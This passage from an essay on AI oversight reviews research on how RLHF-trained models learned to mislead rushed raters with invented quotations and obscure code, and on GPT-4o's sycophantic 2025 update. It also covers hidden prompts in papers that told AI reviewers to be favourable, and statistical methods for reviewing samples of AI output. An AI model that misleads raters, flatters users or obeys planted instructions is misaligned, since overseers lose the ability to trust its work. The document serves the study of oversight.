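In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. They also earned more for correct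 verdicts.

Both tasks had an answer key that didn't depend on these raters. Several people without a time limit had established the right answers to the questions about the passages, and the coding problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

Wen and colleagues used three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about the same kind of passage, and another on votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with a rater's verdict at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63).

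Training raised approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The raters became worse at judging them:

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

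On the reading task with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they didn't rise just because the model had learned to answer the easier questions.

Nine of the ten programming raters made more errors after the model was trained, although the raters hadn't become lazier. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), and raters on the reading task used their full three minutes.

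The raters' comments help explain why. The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradictory, while the trained model invented convincing quotations and statistics and kept to one line of argument. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first. They were also harder to read, so the raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

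Wen and colleagues also trained the models with the full answer key as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the harm to the raters' judgment.

In earlier research, a detection method that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect at finding faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On programs from Wen and colleagues' model, it did little better than guessing. As with errors planted in a manuscript, success at detecting deliberate faults was a poor guide to success at detecting unintended ones.

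The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and nobody could read the whole passage in the three minutes allowed. The study therefore describes rushed raters, and more careful review might do better. It also had only ten programming raters, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### The failed replication

The reading results have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model's input left out the story entirely, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

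A model in that position can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, each of their models chose a single letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions.

They then gave the full stories to both a newer model and the reward model, and let the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, instead of staying flat. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy hardly improved. But the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so missing information doesn't always produce the original result.

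Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The code for the programming task cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence.

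In a published reply, the original researchers say that they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that cutting off text is common in practice. The first point has some merit, since many real raters approve summaries of documents they haven't read. But the paper presented its training as standard, and a developer who gives the reward model enough information to check answers may get the opposite result. The outcome may depend more on what the raters could verify when they produced the training data than on whether the developer used RLHF.

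Some separate evidence suggests that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating after RLHF, 48% more than before. The trained model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were literally true but misleading. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't compare these effects across raters with more or less time to check.

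### How much less approval means

Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and raters approve 80% of those. We can combine these invented figures with the false approval rates that Wen and colleagues measured for the task-specific reward. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs approved | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 205 | 326 |
| Total approved | 605 | 726 |
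| Share of approved outputs that are right | 66% | 55% |

The model is still right only half the time, but its approval rate rises from about 61% to 73%, which could be mistaken for progress. An approved output is now only slightly more likely to be right than one chosen at random.

Correcting for the raters' old error rates makes this worse. Before training, the raters flag 59% of wrong outputs and leave 80% of right ones unflagged. The Rogan-Gladen formula from the planted-error test then correctly estimates that half the outputs are wrong. After training, the raters flag only 27.4% of all outputs. With the old error rates, the formula gives

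(0.274 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.59 + 0.80 − 1) ≈ 0.19.

The company would conclude that the share of wrong outputs had fallen from 50% to about 19%, when it hadn't changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its underlying model, GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

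OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update got through testing. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

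Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. When it had to choose between the users' ratings and the experts' unease, it went with the ratings.

The user trial wasn't an independent check on the training. If people tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will probably do well in a trial that also relies on such ratings. Users were also poorly placed to notice the fault. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can tell immediately whether the reply is encouraging, but may need months to learn whether it was good advice.

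In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user trial looks good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

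OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data from the other changes. It also doesn't prove that companies should always side with uneasy experts, since testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out to be fine. Meehl's advice about specialists who depart from a rule applies here too, so companies could record each objection and count how often the objectors were right.

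More recent studies still find sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a study in which models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In another study, models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on important tasks.

### People have gamed judges before

Some studies of human judgment involve people who set out to fool or influence the judge.

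*Pediatric Malingering* (Faust, Hart and Guilmette, 1988) describes a study in which three children were asked to do badly on tests of brain function, with very little guidance on how to fake it. The researchers sent the results to clinical neuropsychologists. Of the 42 who reviewed a case, 93% diagnosed an abnormality, usually attributing it to a problem in the brain, and none detected the faking. Three children are too few to establish how often faking succeeds. But these children had no practice and no feedback from the experts they fooled, while a model in training gets a score for every attempt.

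Neuropsychologists later came to rely on tests designed to detect faking. Some look difficult but are easy even for most people with brain injuries, so a very low score is suspicious. These tests improved detection by adding a measurement that responds differently to faking than to real injury. Adding such a measurement is more promising than asking the same experts to look harder at the same results.

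Research on lie detection also suggests that people are poor at spotting material designed to convince them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who judged whether others were lying, without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time on average. They identified 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies. If half of all statements are lies, a statement that such a judge calls a lie has only a 55% chance of being one.

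These judges usually had only the speaker's words and manner to go on. A rater who can run a program or open a source should do much better. The finding applies most directly to raters who judge an answer by how honest or competent it sounds.

Automatic graders have been fooled too. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. Commercial essay-grading software gave these essays high marks. Such software relies on features like length and unusual vocabulary, which normally go with good writing but which the nonsense essays also had. A reward model can be fooled in the same way, and during training the model it scores gets many chances to find outputs that fool it.

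Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 manuscripts from 14 institutions. They were written in white text or tiny print and told AI systems to review the paper favourably. A person reading the page would not see them, but software can easily compare the visible text with the full text of the file. This kind of gaming is easier to defeat than a persuasive argument because honest papers contain nothing like it.

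The problem is old, and the human evidence doesn't suggest that expertise alone protects against it. RLHF adds far more practice. A student may learn one teacher's tastes over a year of essays, while RLHF can use many thousands of scored attempts to find whatever raises the score. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, since training favours outputs that score well.

### Measuring raters again after each new model

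A company should treat its raters' error rates as specific to the model version on which they were measured. When it trains a new version, it should establish the correct verdicts for a fresh sample of outputs and have the raters judge those outputs without seeing the verdicts. The sample should contain the new model's own mistakes, because planted errors from an old test won't show whether the model has learned to make mistakes that are harder to notice.

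A change as large as the one in the reading experiment is fairly easy to detect. The company needs about 70 wrong outputs from each version to tell a false approval rate of 65% from one of 41%, assuming the verdicts are independent. It needs many more to detect a small change or to learn which kinds of fault have become harder to see.

Tests should also match how people will use the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A company that tests its model without profiles could miss this increase.

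### Keeping some checks out of training

Ratings used both to train a model and to measure its progress can't reveal the biases that training has exploited, so a developer should keep some raters and tests out of training. New raters can expose a model that has learned the habits of particular people or the quirks of one reward model.

But keeping some raters out of training isn't enough. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the raters who judged the final outputs hadn't supplied the reward on any task, and the trained models still fooled them. People whose judgments weren't used in training can have the same weaknesses as those whose judgments were, just as members of the panels shared errors. The full set of 34 programming tests was a much better check because it covered inputs that the raters hadn't thought to try.

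A held-out test also loses value if the developer uses it repeatedly to decide which version to release. Choosing the version that raters like best out of twenty favours the one that most exploits their biases, as does choosing the highest-scoring of many answers. It is safer to reserve one test for the final decision and replace it regularly.

Developers can also reduce the bias in the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether raters reward responses that agree with claims they should correct, then rebalancing the data. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy more common. But to penalise only agreement with false beliefs, a developer has to know which beliefs are false.

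### Giving raters more time

Three minutes was too little for the reading task, since people without a time limit could establish the right answers. More time should help a rater who knows what to check but can't finish. It may not help one who doesn't know where to look, like the participants who spent twenty minutes researching GPT-4's answers and became more confident in the wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their study can't show how much time would have been enough. A company could find out by giving its raters the same kinds of output with limits of, say, 5, 15 and 45 minutes, then comparing their false approval rates. If the rate stops falling after 15 minutes, longer reviews waste money and the raters need better tools or evidence.

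Any extra time should also go into the ratings used for training. A slow, careful final review will catch some of the faults that quick ratings encouraged, but it would be better not to train the model to produce them.

### Rewarding work that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids training it to persuade, but doesn't make its work easy to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics with correctness as the only goal. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

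The researchers then tried rewarding solutions that a much smaller model could check. They trained this small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model was rewarded in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included those from earlier rounds, so it learned from the errors that earlier verifiers had missed. They used separate sets of problems to train the two models.

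Later verifiers were harder to fool. By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge solutions from before training, and the helpful solutions were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

A developer can copy the most useful part of this design by retraining the reward model on outputs from each new version of the main model, labelled by people who have checked them thoroughly. Like the original experiment, this needs an answer key. In that experiment, the verifier didn't become harder to fool when it was as large as the main model, and training became unstable when it was extremely small.

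Reasoning may be hard to check even when the answer is easy to check. *ContextRL* (2026) describes training that rewards correct final answers, and reports that 8.9% of all sampled responses reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Its other figures imply that these were about 15% of the responses with correct answers. A developer who wants people to rely on a model's reasoning therefore has to check and reward the steps as well as the result.

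## Reviewing a sample when there is too much to read

Even if a developer trains a model to produce work that people can check, someone still has to check it. Two cases from 2026 show how quickly the amount of work can exceed what the available reviewers can check.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it.

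He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
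|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Because volume grew so much, people still reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving about twice as many without comment.

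Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of the merged changes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting undone changes would miss many defects. Developers also made more bug fixes, and He et al. couldn't tell whether these repaired old code or new AI-written code.

The company had no limits on AI spending and was unusually keen on AI tools, so its growth in output is probably near the top of the range. Evidence on code review elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who uses AI than on how reviewers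 treat AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of computing each.

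OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

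Mathematicians struggled even to decide what to read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the abstracts, which filled about 40 pages, was overwhelming.

About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This saves reviewers a lot of work, but someone still has to compare the Lean code with the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Lean proof didn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but the computer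 hadn't checked the argument that readers of the paper would see.

### People miss more when flaws are rare

A larger workload leaves less time for each item. If most of the items are sound, reviewers may also miss a larger share of the flawed ones, because people are worse at finding things that are rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

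Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists, in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, and missed only 12%.

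Part of the explanation is that people sensibly demand stronger evidence for rare events. Suppose a rater notices something odd that is 20 times as common in flawed outputs as in sound ones. If half of all outputs are flawed, an output with this oddity has a 95% chance of being flawed. If only one in 1,000 is flawed, the chance is 2%. A rater who flags only probable flaws will flag the output in the first case and approve it in the second. When missing a flaw would do serious harm, an organisation should therefore ask raters to flag anything suspicious, even if it is probably fine.

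Long periods of watching can also reduce attention. In a 1948 study, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. But in a trial covering nearly 1.2 million women screened for breast cancer in England, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) found that radiologists detected cancers at about the same rate throughout a batch of mammograms. Real work may allow breaks and variety that Mackworth's task didn't, so a fall in attention seems less certain than the effect of rarity.

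### Does this apply to code and text?

The exact figures probably don't carry over. Finding a tool in a picture takes seconds, while finding a fault in a program may require following its logic across several files. The programmer may also never have seen that kind of fault, whereas people in the picture experiment knew what they were looking for.

There is some evidence that the effect extends beyond pictures. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process emails, a few of which were attacks, and found that participants did worse when attacks were rarer. A code reviewer who has approved fifty sound changes in a row has the same reasons to stop looking early.

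Rarity can have the opposite effect when the category is vague. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, asked people to decide whether proposed experiments were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people started rejecting ambiguous ones they would have accepted before. So if harmful answers become rare, raters may widen their idea of what counts as harmful while missing more well-hidden faults, and a rise in flags wouldn't prove that they were being more careful.

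An organisation can measure the effect by giving two comparable groups of raters the same planted faults at different frequencies, such as one program in two and one in fifty. The difference in the share of faults caught shows how much an ordinary test, where faults are common, overstates what raters catch at work.

### What a clean sample proves

When people can't read everything, the simplest solution is to read a random sample. If a share p of outputs are flawed and raters catch every flaw they see, the chance of finding none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest flaw rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%. For 300 outputs,

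(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%.

If reviewers flag no flaws in a random sample of n outputs, the 95% upper limit on the flaw rate is about 3/n. If they catch only a share s of the flaws, the limit rises to about 3/(n × s), because the chance of flagging an output is p × s, where p is the flaw rate. With a sensitivity of 60%, a sample of 300 with no flags rules out only flaw rates above about 1.7%.

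| Outputs read, no flaw found | Possible flaws per million if raters catch all | If raters catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95,000 | 158,000 |
| 300 | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,700 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. The sensitivity has to come from a test where flaws are about as rare as in the real work.

The calculation also assumes that flaws occur independently, but in the OpenAI release, one sign error ruined three manuscripts. If a reviewer chose 300 manuscripts that came in pairs, and both manuscripts in each pair were always right or wrong together, the sample would provide only as much information as 150 independent manuscripts, and the limit would be about 2% instead of 1%. It is better to sample families of results first and then choose one manuscript from each.

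### Random samples and rare disasters

A flaw rate below 1% might be fine for clumsy wording, but not for answers that recommend a lethal dose. Suppose one output in 100,000 contains a severe failure. A million outputs then contain about ten such failures, and a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including any.

If one output in 100,000 is a failure, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers caught only 60% of the failures they read, they would need to read about 500,000 outputs to have the same chance of noticing one.

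A flaw rate estimated from a random sample also counts all flaws equally. Two models can both have a 1% flaw rate even if one makes spelling mistakes and the other deletes customers' files. Reviewers should record how serious each flaw is, but they can learn very little about how common severe failures are from a sample that contains none.

### Reading the riskiest outputs first

In risk-based selection, people review the outputs that are most likely to be flawed or that would do the most damage if they were. For code, these might be changes that affect passwords or payments. For the mathematics manuscripts, reviewers could begin with results that other results depend on but that have no Lean proof.

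Suppose a million outputs contain 100 severe failures. An automatic screen marks 10,000 outputs as risky, and 80 of the failures are among them. A company that can afford to read 1,000 outputs has these options:

| Outputs read | Severe failures expected in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random from all outputs | 0.1 |
| 1,000 chosen at random from the risky group | 8 |
| 800 from the risky group and 200 from the rest | 6.4 |

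Selection makes the readings about 80 times as productive. It may also make reviewers more alert, since they will see flaws more often.

Deliberately reading the worst outputs is a good way to find failures, but the company can't conclude from it that 0.8% of all its outputs contain severe ones. To estimate the overall rate, it has to estimate the rate in each group and weight each rate by the group's size. Even if a sample of 200 from the other 990,000 outputs contained no failures, there could still be nearly 15,000 among them.

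The last option is still worth the small loss, because reviewers can discover kinds of failure that the screen doesn't recognise only by reading outside the risky group. The company should keep this random sample permanently, since retraining mainly removes the failures that people find. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human approval, and to monitor the code that people no longer read.

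### Passing on the uncertain cases

A model judge can do the first reading and escalate the cases it is unsure about, much as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), by Jung and colleagues, starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one only when the first isn't confident enough. If none of the models is confident, the system gives no verdict, and a person can take over.

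The important step is choosing the confidence threshold above which to accept the judge's verdicts. Suppose people have labelled a sample of outputs, and the judge agrees with them on 95% of those where its confidence is above 0.9, 88% where it is above 0.8, and 79% where it is above 0.7. A company that wants at least 85% agreement could set the threshold at 0.8, or a bit higher to allow for sampling error. Jung and colleagues give a statistical guarantee that, with high probability, the accepted verdicts will meet the chosen level of human agreement.

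*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested how often such systems met a target of 85% agreement. Its own method, which learns to estimate the judge's confidence, succeeded more often than the alternatives on all four datasets, so how often a system meets its target in practice depends a good deal on how it measures confidence. In the Chatbot Arena tests, weaker and cheaper models handled most of the cases.

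The guarantee covers only agreement with people, and it holds only while new outputs resemble the labelled ones. At 85% agreement, the judge can differ from people on 15% of the verdicts it accepts, and nobody will notice unless the company checks a random sample of those verdicts. Adding more model judges won't necessarily help, because they often make the same errors.

### Correcting a model judge with human labels

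Sometimes an organisation needs to know the overall flaw rate, not which outputs are flawed. It could have a model judge read everything, but the result would include the judge's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to correct the result:

estimated flaw rate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample.

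Each verdict is 1 for a flaw and 0 for none. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 100,000 outputs. People then label a random sample of 1,000 and find flaws in 11.0%, while the judge flags 8.2% of the same sample. The estimate is

8.0% + (11.0% − 8.2%) = 10.8%.

The correction removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause, as long as the sample is random. The judge's accuracy affects only the precision of the estimate. If the judge and the human reviewers disagree on 42 of the 1,000 outputs, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the human sample alone. The company would have needed about 2,300 human labels for the same precision without the judge.

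*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing systems either treat a model judge's verdicts as the truth or use informal fixes, such as asking the judge several times. Its method instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, much as the Rogan-Gladen correction does, and can allow those rates to differ between types of output.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If people catch only 60% of flaws, the corrected figure estimates what people would have flagged if they had read everything, which is still too low. The sample for human review should therefore be small enough for experts to examine each output properly.

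### When the judge is no better than the model

If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is Kohli's summary of a result that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a model gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and a judge also gives 100 wrong verdicts per 1,000. With the formula above, the judge saves no labels at all, because its mistakes add at least as much uncertainty as its correct verdicts remove. We can do better by multiplying every judge's verdict in the formula by a weight below 1. With the best possible weight and unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones:

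| The judge's 100 mistakes | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| All are false alarms | 44% |
| Half are false alarms and half are missed flaws | 20% |
| All are missed flaws | 0% |

In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so half of its flags are mistaken. In the worst case, it approves everything, which provides no information. As the model and judge both become more accurate, the saving in the first row approaches but never reaches 50%.

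This limit matters most to a developer with the strongest model available, because no better judge exists. A company testing an older or smaller model can use a stronger judge and save more labels. In the previous example, the judge saved more than half the labels because it was wrong on only about 4% of outputs, while the model was wrong on 11%. A developer might get past the limit by giving the judge information the model didn't have, such as the results of running a program, if this makes the judge more accurate than the model on that task.

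Even the maximum saving doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters. Halving a sample of 300,000 leaves 150,000 outputs for people to read.

### A trial of AI-sorted mammograms

Medicine has the best evidence that AI can safely reduce the amount people read. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard or to a system in which an AI program first scored each mammogram for risk. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the AI marked as suspicious.

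Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the latest results in *The Lancet* in 2026. The results include interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
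| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without a higher rate of false alarms among healthy women. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, so the result met their standard, but it doesn't establish that AI prevented interval cancers.

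The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have grown so slowly that they would have caused no trouble for years, or ever. Finding them raises the measured sensitivity even if it doesn't help the patient. Longer follow-up should show how many of them mattered.

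The trial was possible because missed cancers often surface later. Counting only the cancers found at screening would have left out those the AI system missed. Follow-up and random assignment let the researchers compare the misses in the two groups, although the feedback came too late to help the radiologists learn from each case.

A software company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning changes to AI-sorted review or its usual process, then tracing later failures to the changes that caused them. It would need many changes if serious failures are rare, but He and colleagues had records of 196,212 pull requests from one company. The trial should keep at least one human review of each change in both groups at first. A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so it provides no evidence about skipping human review, as the company in He and colleagues' study did for about a third of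 its pull requests.

Such a trial would miss software faults that surface too late, and it would work even less well for long-term advice. Mathematical errors are most likely to surface in results that other people use, so a mistake in one of the 722 manuscripts could go unnoticed for years if nobody builds on that manuscript.
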